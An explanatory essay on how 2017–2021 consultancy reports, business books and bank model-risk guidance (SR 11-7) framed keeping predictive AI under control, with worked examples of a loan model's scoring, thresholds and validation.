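# How the 2017–2021 enterprise responsible-AI literature framed keeping AI under control

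## What was this literature, and what kind of AI was it about?

Here, "enterprise responsible-AI literature" means the reports, books and toolkits that consultancies, technology companies and business authors published between 2017 and 2021 on how an organisation should manage the risks of the artificial intelligence it built or bought. The intended readers were executives, risk managers, auditors and data scientists, mostly in large companies. The literature usually dealt with predictive models, which are trained on past data to output a score, a class or a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will not repay. The word "control" appeared often and had two senses. It could mean the ability to direct, correct and stop a system or, as auditors use the word, a procedure that lowers a risk, such as a sign-off before launch or a limit on who may change the model.

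This literature has no sharp boundary. It drew on academic research on fairness, government guidance and statements of ethical principle. By 2019, more than 70 documents of ethical principles for AI were in circulation, according to PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. PwC complained that businesses found such principles hard to dispute but also hard to turn into daily decisions. The enterprise literature offered to translate the principles into those decisions.

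### Reports, principles, books and manuals

Consultancy reports came from KPMG, PwC, McKinsey, Accenture, Deloitte and BCG, among others. A good example is KPMG's *Controlling AI* (Sokalski, Klous and Chandrasekaran, 2019). It opens in a boardroom, where directors ask two executives why an algorithm refused loans to applicants of a certain age group or race, and neither can answer. The report then presents a framework, followed by an offer of services. Other reports were drier. For *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), KPMG's British arm held workshops in London with internal auditors from five large companies, which produced a list of 106 controls. McKinsey presented similar material in an interactive chart, *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them*, which follows a system from conception to use.

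Technology companies published principles for their own conduct, as Google and Microsoft did in 2018. They also released software for developers, such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit for measuring and correcting bias that came out the same year.

The management books and the practitioner manuals shade into each other, but a manager could read the first four below without knowing any statistics, or very little, while the last two expect a reader with a system to build:

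- Paul Daugherty and Jim Wilson, *Human + Machine* (2018), on redesigning work around people and AI systems together. A review from Air University Press picks out its central idea, "the missing middle", the ground where the two collaborate.
- Kartik Hosanagar, *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence* (2019), on how algorithms steer everyday choices, with a proposed bill of rights for the people they affect.
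- Tobias Baer, *Understand, Manage, and Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2019), on where bias enters a model and what business users and data scientists can each do about it.
- Virginia Dignum, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a computer scientist's account of designing for accountability, responsibility and transparency.
- Rashed Haq, *Enterprise Artificial Intelligence Transformation* (2020), on introducing AI across a company. Its chapter *Managing Model Risk* starts from mortgage applications, résumé sorting and the retailer Target, whose coupons for nursery furniture reached a teenager before her father knew she was pregnant.
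- Patrick Hall, Navdeep Gill and Benjamin Cox, *Responsible Machine Learning* (2020), a short manual of practices for teams that build and run models.

### What prompted it

KPMG was already writing about trust in "data and analytics" in 2016, so this literature did not begin with a scandal. But a few events between 2016 and 2018 supplied its stock examples and added to its urgency.

In *Machine Bias*, published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. They compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether those people reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did, it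 had rated 28.0% of black defendants as lower risk, against 47.7% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the analysis, and a long dispute followed over which measure of fairness was right.

That September, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction*. She argued that models which score teachers, sort CVs or refuse loans can harm more people than any single prejudiced manager could. According to Scientific American's review of the book, the models she criticized had opacity, scale and damage in common.

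The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. There were exceptions, such as when the decision was necessary for a contract. Still, a bank that used an algorithm to refuse loans now had a legal reason to check whether a person was involved in the decision.

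The story that business readers probably remember best appeared in October 2018. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that Amazon had trained an experimental system on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and that the system had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Dastin relied on five unnamed people familiar with the project. Amazon replied that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Two details complicate the usual lesson about AI bias. Amazon noticed the problem itself, in 2015, within about a year of starting. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources gave its nearly random results as a reason for closing the project.

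The consultancies soon began citing these cases. PwC's guide used the ProPublica and Reuters stories as its two examples of known bias, and Sokalski and colleagues pointed to the GDPR as a sign that oversight was coming.

### A loan model, step by step

Lending was the literature's favourite example, and one loan model is enough to explain the vocabulary.

Suppose a bank wants to know which applicants will fail to repay. It collects its old applications. Sokalski and colleagues imagined a million of them, with 100 attributes for each; income, existing debts and years in the current job would be typical. The bank also records how each loan turned out. Training is the search for a formula that reproduces those outcomes as closely as possible. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods and long a standard one in credit scoring, the formula is

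p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀))

where each x is an attribute, each w is a weight, and p is the estimated probability of default. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The training procedure adjusts them, over and over, until the errors on past loans stop shrinking. The bank then tries the formula on old loans that it kept out of training, to see whether the model has found a real pattern or only memorised its examples.

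A lending model learns different things depending on the outcome it is trained to predict. The glossary in KPMG's 2018 report suggests training data that contain the underwriters' past decisions and "maybe" whether the loans defaulted. If the model is trained to predict the decisions, it learns to imitate the underwriters, including their prejudices. Training it on repayment instead teaches it about borrowers, but only those the bank chose to lend to.

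For a new applicant, the model returns a score, say a probability of default of p = 0.08. To turn scores into decisions, the bank needs a threshold, which its managers set and the model does not learn in training. If the bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $9,000 on one that defaults, lending is profitable on average when (1 − p) × 1,000 is greater than p × 9,000, which means p is below 0.10. The applicant at 0.08 gets the loan, and another at 0.12 does not. If the cost of a default rises, the threshold falls, and some people lose access to credit even though their circumstances have not changed.

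COMPAS shows how much this choice of cut-off can affect the results. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk in its main comparison. With that cut-off, black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled higher risk. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

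Deployment means connecting the model to live applications. The model may refuse applicants automatically, or it may give a loan officer a score as advice. Lenders usually leave the weights alone until they retrain the model, but Sokalski and colleagues wrote at length about "continuous-learning" algorithms, which keep adjusting to new data. Many of the dangers they listed arise after launch.

These models differ from the systems that most people now call AI. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing, and people use it for almost anything. A bank can check a loan model's predictions against records of repaid and defaulted loans, but there is no such record for checking an essay or a piece of legal advice, and a language model has too many uses to list and approve beforehand. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such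 as a web browser or a programming environment, with limited human direction. The loan model only returns a number, and other software or a clerk moves the money and writes to the applicant. If the bank stops trusting the model and still employs underwriters, it can ignore the score and send the applications back to them.

The literature occasionally looked beyond predictive models. PwC mentioned chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. KPMG's 2018 report recounted how Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages in March 2016, and how Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The report also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that machines more capable than people could threaten humanity. It set that worry aside, without dismissing it, in favour of "practical risks" for companies adopting the technology. This was a reasonable choice for a 2018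 guide for internal auditors, but it meant that the detailed advice was developed around systems like the loan model.

### How prepared were companies?

The largest survey was the one KPMG commissioned from the research firm Forrester for *Guardians of trust* (2018). PwC gave the fullest account of practice and published its results in a press release, *Leaders Need to Take Responsibility for, and Action on, Responsible AI Practices* (2019), and again in its guide.

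| Sponsor and date | Who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, July 2017 | 2,190 IT and business decision makers in nine countries | 35% had a high level of trust in their own organisation's analytics; 92% worried about damage to its reputation |
| KPMG, November 2016 and 2017 | More than 120 internal auditors at KPMG conferences | Over 80% were not confident about the governance of AI; 70% were not clear how they would audit it |
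| PwC, May–June 2019 | About 250 people who completed PwC's own diagnostic | 20% had clearly defined processes for identifying AI risks; 56% would find it hard to explain what had caused an AI error |

PwC found that 39% of respondents who had applied AI at scale were only "somewhat" sure that they knew how to stop it if it went wrong. PwC did not give the size of that subgroup in its release, so the percentage may be based on a few dozen people. It also did not explain how it found its 250 respondents. They were taking a self-assessment from the toolkit PwC was launching that week, and people who take such a test are unlikely to be representative of executives. They may have been more worried than average or further along with AI.

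*Controlling AI*, by Sokalski and colleagues, gave a less well-supported figure, stating that "some 70%" of leaders did not know how to govern algorithms. It gave no sample or survey question, only a footnote to an earlier KPMG article, *Why AI Must Be Included in Audits* (2018). The figure may come from the poll of internal auditors, which produced the same percentage on a related subject in the same period. If so, the claim about leaders and algorithms in general rests on what some 120 auditors at KPMG's own conferences said about how they would approach an audit. The poll result is itself uncertain, since KPMG's 2018 report puts the share of auditors who were unclear about their approach at 70% on one page and at "well over three quarters" on another.

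Something similar seems to have happened in the trade press. BigDATAwire's *Frameworks Seek to Control AI* (2019) attributes both the 92% of executives who feared for their reputation and the more than 80% who lacked confidence in the governance of AI to a single KPMG survey. But the second figure matches the auditors' poll, and the first comes from a Forrester question about "data and analytics models", a category that includes many ordinary spreadsheets.

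The surveys agree that formal procedures were rare in 2019. KPMG's interviews with executives in charge of AI strategy support this, since most of their companies were still working out who had authority over AI. That general finding is safe to believe, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

### Authors with something to sell

One reason to read this literature cautiously is that the firms measuring the problem also sold services to address it. KPMG launched a service called AI in Control in February 2019. KPMG's sales sheet (2019) quotes Sander Klous, the service's global lead, warning that "one misguided algorithm" can cause serious harm, and presents the City of Amsterdam as a client. *Controlling AI*, which Klous co-authored, appeared in June. It used the Amsterdam case again and spent its closing pages on the service and its "key differentiators". By September KPMG had a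 joint version with IBM (KPMG, 2019), built on Watson OpenScale, IBM's software for monitoring models. According to the small print in *Controlling AI*, some of the services may not be permissible for companies whose accounts KPMG audits.

PwC's guide ends its argument with the words "PwC can help". Daugherty was Accenture's chief technology and innovation officer, and Wilson ran research there (Accenture, 2018). Their book drew on their work at the firm and on research on 1,500 organisations, according to the Aspen Institute (2018). Gill and Cox worked for H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software. Hosanagar and Dignum, as university professors, had less at stake commercially. O'Neil, the best-known critic of the models, had by then founded a firm that audited algorithms, and she joined KPMG in launching AI in Control. She hoped the partnership would "scale up the algorithm review process",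 according to the announcement carried by Stockwatch.

Companies that did not know how to govern their algorithms were prospective clients for the consultants, which is a good reason to discount the figures on how many such companies there were. This does not make the advice wrong. Consultants see the inside of many companies, and an auditor's habit of asking who signed what is useful.

The literature found readers. McKinsey's *Top Ten* (2019) lists the analytics articles most popular with visitors to its website that year. "Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence" came first, and four of the other nine were about the risks of machine learning, bias, ethics or responsible AI. McKinsey didn't publish reader numbers, and an article's popularity doesn't show that companies changed their procedures.

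## What did its authors mean by keeping AI under control?

The most popular of those articles, McKinsey Quarterly's *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, came out in the same year as KPMG's *Controlling AI* and PwC's practical guide. All three firms offered readers control over AI without defining "control". The easiest way to find out what they meant is to look at what they thought could go wrong and what they told companies to do about it.

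### Three lists of failures

Sokalski and colleagues wrote that people guided steam and mastered flight, and that AI will likewise need "our understanding and control of its build and actions". In the next sentence they drew a more modest conclusion, that companies need an overall management policy for AI.

In the boardroom scene that follows, nobody has lost the power to switch the loan model off. The executives' trouble is that they cannot explain it. Sokalski and colleagues called this a "trust gap" and proposed four "trust anchors" to close it:

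- **Integrity** is about the soundness of the model, and they compared checking it to a house inspection. The company should know where the training data came from, and should verify that no later change has compromised the algorithm's original goal. It should also watch for drift, a change in incoming data, or in its relation to outcomes, that makes a trained model less accurate.
- **Explainability** means that people can understand why the model made a prediction, especially if they have to act on it.
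- **Fairness** requires attributes that are relevant and permitted. It also requires a watch for proxies, since a postal code can stand in for ethnicity or income.
- **Resilience** is the model's ability to withstand attacks and bad data. The basic measures are to limit access to the model and to monitor it.

PwC addressed much the same topics with five "dimensions". Governance is the foundation, and the others are ethics and regulation, interpretability and explainability, robustness and security, and bias and fairness. PwC's *Artificial Intelligence you can trust*, the web page that advertised its toolkit, presented each dimension as a question a director might ask, such as "Who is accountable for your AI system?" or "Will your AI behave as intended?"

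The same page has a wider list of six classes of risk. "Performance" covers errors, bias, opaqueness and instability. "Security" includes break-ins, privacy and adversarial attacks, which are inputs crafted to fool a model. "Economic" ranges from lost jobs to the concentration of power in a few companies, and "societal" includes the spread of autonomous weapons. "Ethical" has one entry, "values misalignment". PwC explained that the specific objectives designers give an AI system may compete with the values of the organisation and society around it, which is a fair summary of the problem that technical alignment researchers were working on. The sixth class, "control", has only two risks, AI going "rogue" and an inability to control malevolent AI.

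McKinsey Quarterly sorted AI risks into five groups by where they start. Under "data difficulties", a hospital removes a patient's name from one part of a record but leaves it in the doctor's notes. Under "technology troubles", a financial institution's compliance software misses trading problems because its data feeds no longer include all the trades. "Security snags" include fraudsters who combine harmless-looking company data to create false identities. "Models misbehaving" covers bias and instability, as well as AI features that a vendor adds with little notice to software the company already uses. "Interaction issues" involve the people around the model, such as an operator who is slow to override a machine, or a sales team whose habits train a sales tool to ignore some customers.

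McKinsey grouped its remedies under three principles. "Clarity" means ranking the risks, "breadth" means company-wide rules, and "nuance" means extra safeguards for particular systems. The article illustrates clarity with a European bank whose chief operating officer brought together leaders from business, IT, security and risk management. Poor or biased product recommendations unexpectedly ranked near the top of their list.

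The three schemes overlap a great deal:

| What goes wrong | Sokalski and colleagues | PwC | McKinsey Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is wrong, or gets worse over time | Integrity | Robustness and security | Technology troubles; models misbehaving |
| The output is unfair to a group | Fairness | Bias and fairness | Models misbehaving |
| Nobody can explain the output | Explainability | Interpretability and explainability | Limits on model types, under "nuance" |
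| Someone attacks the model or its data | Resilience | Robustness and security | Security snags |
| Nobody clearly answers for the result | Accountability, within the fairness anchor | Governance | Oversight and separate duties, under "breadth" |
| People misread or wrongly override the output | No separate anchor | No separate dimension | Interaction issues |

In this shared view, a company has lost control of a system when it cannot predict, explain or answer for what the system does. The system may be entirely passive. For example, a credit model that has become less accurate without anyone noticing is out of control in this sense, even though the IT department could turn it off.

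### From control to controls

These texts start with control as an ability, but most of their pages are about controls in the auditor's sense.

The clearest case is the "control" entry on PwC's page. It lists two risks as dramatic as any in this literature, but the advice above them is to give AI, like any other technology, organisation-wide oversight "with clearly-identified risks and controls". It is hard to see how a committee and a risk register would help against a malevolent machine, and PwC neither explained this nor described such a machine.

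McKinsey's companion chart, *Where AI risks arise and how to control for them*, pairs 15 risks with "control examples". One risk is that a chatbot learns from social media and becomes increasingly offensive. McKinsey suggests testing it on data from outside the training sample and periodically checking its performance. Both are sensible procedures, but neither would stop the chatbot in the middle of an offensive conversation. Another risk is that a loan officer lets a bad credit decision stand or overrides a good one. For this, McKinsey suggests tracking errors and overrides and looking for their causes.

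In the sales pages that close *Controlling AI*, Sokalski and colleagues offered "testing of controls" and dashboards for monitoring "key controls and metrics". A client would be monitoring the procedures as well as the model. The dashboards were also supposed to help the client correct problems as they arose, so the older sense of control remained, but as one item among several.

A bank might have signed approvals for its loan model, records of the training data, a list of who may change the code and a monthly report on drift. If the model starts refusing everybody on a Friday night and no one on duty has the authority to send the applications back to the underwriters, the bank has very little control over the model despite all these controls. Conversely, a small lender with no paperwork may have a manager who can switch the model off in a minute but has no way of noticing when to do so.

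An auditor could fairly reply that large organisations can control things only through procedures. A finance director cannot watch every purchase, and relies on approval limits and reconciliations. The shift from "control" to "controls" seems to follow when an aim reaches the people who have to carry it out. But someone still has to check that the procedures together give the organisation the ability to control its AI. PwC India's *With AI's great power comes great responsibility* (2019) reports a survey that asked almost 1,000 executives and decision makers, in India and elsewhere, how confident they were that they could detect and shut down a malfunctioning AI system. Globally, 65% were not confident, and in India 81% were not. The question combined detection and shutdown, and PwC India's commentary mentions only detection, so the respondents may have been more worried about noticing a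 fault than about stopping it.

An older document, PwC's *Accelerating innovation* (2017), came closer to joining the two senses of control. It advised companies to build their controls in layers, with a "hard control layer" at the bottom containing red lines and instructions for what to do when the system crosses one. PwC's example was a maximum transaction value for a trading algorithm. For a system that talks to customers, it suggested a "behaviour inhibitor" that overrides the main algorithm when there is a risk of inappropriate language or a breach of regulations. An auditor can test a cap on trade size, and the cap also limits what the machine can do. In its 2019 guide, PwC asked what controls a company needs "to track performance and pinpoint problems", but the guide has no red lines or inhibitors.

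### What "going rogue" meant

The word "rogue" appears several times in these texts and usually means something more modest than it suggests. In 2017 PwC wanted companies to be able to detect and correct "rogue" components, meaning faulty parts, or, failing that, to shut them down without taking the whole platform offline. Sokalski and colleagues wrote of AI "getting it wrong or going rogue" just after several paragraphs on attackers who poison models or tamper with training data. They advised finding out who trained the model, for what purpose and on which data. This advice makes sense if the worry is that someone has corrupted the model or that it has drifted, but it would be odd if the worry were a machine with plans of its own.

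PwC India used the heading "Controlling AI" for another problem, the misuse of AI. Its first example is a fraud in which criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and took more than €200,000. In the second, researchers at the University of Melbourne used AI to re-identify people in an anonymised health dataset. In both cases the AI did what its users wanted. PwC India advised companies to make sure that other people, or other AI systems, could not misuse their AI.

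Only "malevolent AI" implies a system with bad intentions, and PwC did not keep the phrase everywhere. The control class on PwC Malaysia's web page *AI you can trust* (2021) contains a lack of human agency, "detecting rogue AI and unintended consequences", and a lack of clear accountability, all of which a manager can do something about. The same revision replaced the "ethical" class with an "enterprise" one, which lists damage to reputation first and values misalignment last. PwC's later paper on generative AI, *Driving trust and security in AI*, separates the dramatic and everyday meanings that the older list had combined in one entry. It includes "control risk" among the risks of an AI system and "AI takeover risk" among those facing a country or the world.

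Apart from those few words about rogue and malevolent machines, the consultancies did not consider a system that might resist correction. Researchers outside the business press were arguing about that possibility. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* lists "we can always just switch it off" among the forms of denial common in the field.

### Whose loss counted

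The harm these documents warn about is very often harm to the company. Sokalski and colleagues described business leaders as "on the hook for preserving the brand reputation", and a loan officer as someone who "represents the brand". McKinsey Quarterly ended by warning of "a potential existential crisis", meaning one "that could bring the organization to its knees". In debates about advanced AI, the phrase usually refers to a threat to humanity's survival.

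The consultants did write about harm to people. McKinsey Quarterly mentioned discrimination, accidents and loss of life before reputational damage. PwC wrote that "above all" AI systems must be safe for the people whose lives they affect, and its list of risks included "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons", which it mentioned only once. But when these firms explained why a board should act, they tended to point to what the company could lose.

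Reputational damage is a seriously flawed guide to which failures matter, because a company's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out, though citing it is an understandable way to get a board's attention. Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses people over sixty and no journalist ever looks into it. The applicants lose a good deal without any damage to the brand. The bank's records won't reveal the mistake either, because nobody can repay or default on a loan they never received. McKinsey's article came closest to the applicant's perspective, since it counted a model as misbehaving if it left people who were refused a loan with no idea how to reverse the decision.

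The consultancies also worried about companies using too little AI. As evidence of a trust gap, Sokalski and colleagues cited a KPMG survey in which 66% of chief executives had overlooked computer analysis because it contradicted their experience or intuition. KPMG saw these executives as part of the problem, though they could equally be described as exercising control over a machine, wisely or not. PwC said openly in 2017 that it aimed to accelerate innovation by giving boards enough assurance to go ahead. It wrote that the "big risk" was AI operating "beyond the boundaries of reasonable control", and it listed boards delaying or shelving new projects among the bad consequences.

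### More capable AI in the business books

The consultants rarely mentioned machines that might match or exceed human general intelligence. McKinsey Quarterly referred once, in passing, to "the holy grail of 'general intelligence'". The management books discussed the subject more.

Daugherty and Wilson's *Human + Machine* (2018) tries to dispel the fear of machines before turning to its main discussion. A summary by IADS, an association of department stores, lists three myths that the book sets out to correct. The first two are "Robots are coming for us" and "Machines will take our jobs". Since these are listed separately, the first presumably refers to the hostile machines of films. The press was more interested in the second. Digital Trends reported Daugherty's view that it was neither inevitable nor likely that machines would ultimately replace people at work, and contrasted it with a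 PwC estimate that 38% of American jobs might be at risk by the 2030s.

The book's answer to both fears is collaboration. Its introduction, *What's Our Role in the Age of AI?*, opens at a BMW plant in Dingolfing, Germany, where a worker prepares a gear casing and a lightweight robot arm puts a twelve-pound gear into it. The scene is good evidence that people and robots could share a production line in 2018, but it has little bearing on whether people could control a machine much more capable than a robot arm.

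Sanders and Wood (2020), in *The Humachine*, gave the subject a whole chapter, "Pathways to Superintelligence". Nada Sanders is a professor of business and John Wood is a lawyer, and their book is a strange and likeable mixture of management advice and philosophy. They work out how a robot might qualify for the US presidency, which depends on whether "born" can include "assembled". They were impressed by how narrow AI's abilities were. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do nothing except play chess.

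Their main idea comes from the contests Kasparov organised next, in which people could use computers. Two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers won one open tournament, ahead of several teams of grandmasters with computers. The pair had spent four years building a database that showed which of them usually did better in a given kind of position, so they knew when to defer to each other. They also had a method for deciding when to trust the computer. "Kasparov's Law", which is drawn from this result, is that ordinary people with ordinary machines and a good process can beat both a strong computer alone and stronger players with a worse process.

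Two years after the book first appeared, Sanders and Wood set out what this meant for superintelligence in *Combining Humans and Machines in an Emerging Form of Enterprise* (2021). They followed Nick Bostrom in defining it as an intelligence that vastly outstrips human performance across all relevant domains, and agreed with him that creating one would be the biggest challenge humanity will ever face. They concluded that the concept is relevant to business leaders who want their organisations "to remain competitive in the long run".

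Sanders and Wood considered four possible routes to superintelligence. They judged three of them impractical for a business: biological enhancement, simulation of a whole brain, and electrodes in the skull. The fourth route was collective. A company that linked people, machines and good processes could become an "organizational network superintelligence", using technology it already had. Their list omits artificial intelligence, the first path that Bostrom discusses in his book. Sanders and Wood doubted that AI would ever reach the general intelligence needed to run a company, "at least not on relevant time horizons" for corporate leaders.

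So "superintelligence" kept Bostrom's definition but was no longer tied to his question of how people could control something far more intelligent than themselves. If the superintelligence is a well-run company, its executives are already in charge of it, and the question hardly comes up. The evidence for the new meaning is also thin. Sanders and Wood conceded that the tournament was "just one result", yet elsewhere in the same article they wrote that Kasparov's Law "proves" their case. Chess also has clear rules and results that everybody accepts, unlike most decisions in a company.

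### Why a narrow view made sense

In 2019, the companies these consultants advised could not have bought a superintelligent system or anything close to one. In the KPMG survey of American chief executives that Sokalski and colleagues cited, 31% had fully implemented AI for some of their processes, 47% had begun limited use and the rest were running pilots. Companies at that stage were going to have problems with their data long before they had problems with a machine's intentions. The institution in McKinsey's article that missed trading problems, for example, needed somebody to check that the data feed was complete.

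The well-known failures of the period point the same way. Amazon's recruiting tool, Microsoft's Tay and COMPAS all fit somewhere in the consultants' lists.

A more dramatic picture of the danger could even have done harm. McKinsey Quarterly listed typical excuses from executives, including that their company did not use AI "in anything that could 'blow up,' like self-driving cars". An executive who thinks of AI risk as crashes and killer robots will not look hard at a credit model or a new feature in the sales software. A dull list of data errors and missing sign-offs was a more useful warning for that reader.

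The consultancy PwC admitted in 2017 that "no one can guarantee good behaviours from complex autonomous agents", and described machines that act on their own as a technology still in development. But the advice for such systems was much less detailed. PwC's best example was the flash crash of 2010, when financial markets plunged and, on PwC's account, several AI systems had interacted in ways that nobody intended or sufficiently monitored. In one short paragraph on the subject, PwC recommended planning for different scenarios, understanding one's own vulnerabilities and responding quickly.

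## How did bank model-risk rules become the template?

The consultants could give detailed advice on ordinary predictive models because much of it already existed. Banks had long used formulas to decide whom to lend to, and bank supervisors had worked out how to check them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on credit scoring models as early as 1997, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

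In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published the more general *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which runs to 21 pages and never mentions AI or machine learning. People in banking call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it. It describes model risk management, the practice of listing, ranking, independently checking and monitoring the models a bank uses to make decisions. SR 11-7 was guidance, not law, but it set out the "supervisory expectations" of the agencies that examined banks.

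The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that turns the estimates into useful business information. The definition is broad enough to include methods that take expert opinion as input, provided that the output is quantitative.

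Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions that rely on incorrect or misused model outputs. Even a sound model can cause harm if someone misapplies it, for instance by using a car-loan model to judge small businesses.

### One loan model goes through the process

Suppose that the bank from the earlier example wants to put its loan model into use.

The consumer-lending department will use the model, so it is the "model owner" and is responsible for the model's performance. The developers start with a statement of purpose, perhaps "to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan defaults within two years". They document the theory, the data and the alternatives they considered, and test the model on extreme inputs as well as typical ones. If they lack an applicant's income and use the neighbourhood average instead, they have to identify and justify that proxy.

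The model then needs an entry in the bank's inventory. One designated party maintains this list of all the bank's models. The entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned checks, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. Models under development belong on the list too, so this one should appear there before it scores any applicants.

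Next the bank decides how much scrutiny the model deserves. SR 11-7 has no official tiers. The regulators wrote that risk rises with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, how widely it is used and its potential impact, and they left each bank to rank its own models by these factors. A model that decides every personal loan would rank near the top, well above one that forecasts how much stationery the branches need.

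Validation, the central step, comes next. The validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor will use it, and who have no stake in the result. They question the choice of variables and check whether the old loans in the training data resemble the applications the bank receives now. They also change the inputs slightly to see how the output changes. In the logistic formula given earlier, if the weight on years in the current job is −0.1, one more year should move an applicant from p = 0.08 to about 0.073. A jump to 0.30 after a similarly small change would suggest an unstable model or a mistake in the code.

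If a model has a significant deficiency, the bank should withhold it, or release it only under very tight constraints, until someone fixes the problem. If the developers cannot fix it within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. When a bank has too little data for a proper check, it may still go ahead if it records the gap, tells senior management and adds other safeguards. Risk-control staff can restrict a model's use or grant temporary exceptions from the usual validation, with limits such as a deadline for finishing it.

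All this depends on what the regulators called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on lending volume has the wrong incentive, and one who cannot follow the mathematics cannot challenge the model, however independent they are. To assess influence, the regulators suggested looking for actual cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. If there are none, either the bank's developers are remarkably good or its validators are being ignored. This test is probably the shrewdest idea in the document, because a bank cannot pass it by producing an organisation chart.

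Once the model is live, the bank locks the code so that only approved people can change it and compares the scores with an outside benchmark, such as credit bureau data. It also studies overrides, cases where a loan officer ignores or reverses the score. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.

Finally, the bank compares the forecasts with what happened, which the regulators called outcomes analysis. One form of it is back-testing. Say the bank made 2,000 loans to people with a score of p = 0.08. It should expect about 160 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the number should fall 95% of the time within

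np ± 1.96√(np(1 − p)) = 160 ± 24

or between 136 and 184. If 210 borrowers default, the validators have to find out why. With the earlier figures of $1,000 earned on a good loan and $9,000 lost on a bad one, those extra 50 defaults turn an expected profit of $400,000 into a loss of $100,000. The formula is too strict in a recession, when many borrowers get into trouble together, and the regulators warned that back-testing does not always give an unambiguous answer. It is slow as well. The bank needs two years to test a two-year forecast, so the regulators also recommended "early warning" measures from shortly after launch. Missed first payments would be an obvious one.

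At least once a year, the bank reviews whether the model still works as intended and whether the existing checks are enough. Internal auditors check that the validation took place, that the validators had the skill and authority to do it, and that the model inventory is complete, but they don't repeat the validators' calculations.

### From banks to everyone else

Burt, Shirrell and colleagues (2018), who were not bankers, were the first to adapt this process openly for machine learning. They wrote *Beyond Explainability* for lawyers, compliance staff and data scientists in any industry. Two of them worked for Immuta, a data-management company, which published the paper with the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation. The Future of Privacy Forum (2018) announced it as the "first-ever framework" of its kind for practitioners. This overstated its originality, since the paper credits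 SR 11-7 as an inspiration and borrows "effective challenge" from it by name.

Burt and colleagues kept the separation between builders, checkers and auditors, and put lawyers among the checkers. They wanted reviews at least every six months. They also recommended that data scientists who validate one project build models on another, so that expertise does not concentrate in one group. They said executive committees should stop approving individual models and focus on the process, because these approvals could delay production.

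Burt and colleagues' most useful addition was that everyone involved, from developer to auditor, should know how to remove the model from use, what would replace it and how its removal would affect the business. Their closing checklist includes whether the auditors have enough authority to pull a model they consider too risky. SR 11-7 gave control staff power to restrict a model's use, but it did not require the whole team to know how to withdraw one. Burt and colleagues also warned that nobody can certify a model as free from risk.

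McKinsey's *Derisking machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2019) was written for banks that already had a model-risk process and worried that it was not enough for machine learning. One bank had forbidden its HR department to use a machine-learning résumé screener. US regulators had issued no instructions specific to machine learning, but had said that existing guidelines such as SR 11-7 (2011) were broad enough to cover it. Supervisors had thus told banks to keep using the 2011 method, and consultants already had versions to sell, which helps explain why it spread.

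McKinsey's version came from Risk Dynamics, its model-validation arm. It had eight dimensions and 25 elements, and McKinsey described it as fully consistent with SR 11-7. To cover machine learning, the firm modified 12 of the elements and added six:

- Interpretability, or whether people can understand the results. One bank worked for months on a product-recommendation engine, and its relationship managers ignored the recommendations because they could not explain them. McKinsey left the standard to each bank's appetite for risk, except where the law requires reasons, as it does when a US lender refuses credit.
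- Bias, including unfairness to groups of people and the technical habits of an algorithm. A bank looking for money laundering used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The method favoured occupation, which has many possible values, over country, which was the better predictor.
- Feature engineering, the work of turning raw data into inputs. One institution's automated software found that certain sequences of letters in an application predicted fraud, which was nonsense.
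- Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. A poor choice can make a model inaccurate or unstable.
- Production readiness. A US bank spent heavily on a fraud model and then discovered that it was too slow for live transactions.
- Dynamic calibration, in which a model adjusts itself to new data. McKinsey thought this might suit algorithmic trading. For credit decisions, a bank might first demand clear proof that it works better than a fixed model.

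McKinsey attributed the letter-sequence error to software that maximised performance on data outside the training sample. Software that tries enough odd features will find some that do well by luck, even on that data. A validator who asks why letters should have anything to do with fraud can catch an error that the statistical test missed. For a similar reason, McKinsey wanted a business case for each input to an important credit model. Debt relative to income would pass, but frequent use of cash machines might not, since the bank would be penalising customers for using a service it advertises.

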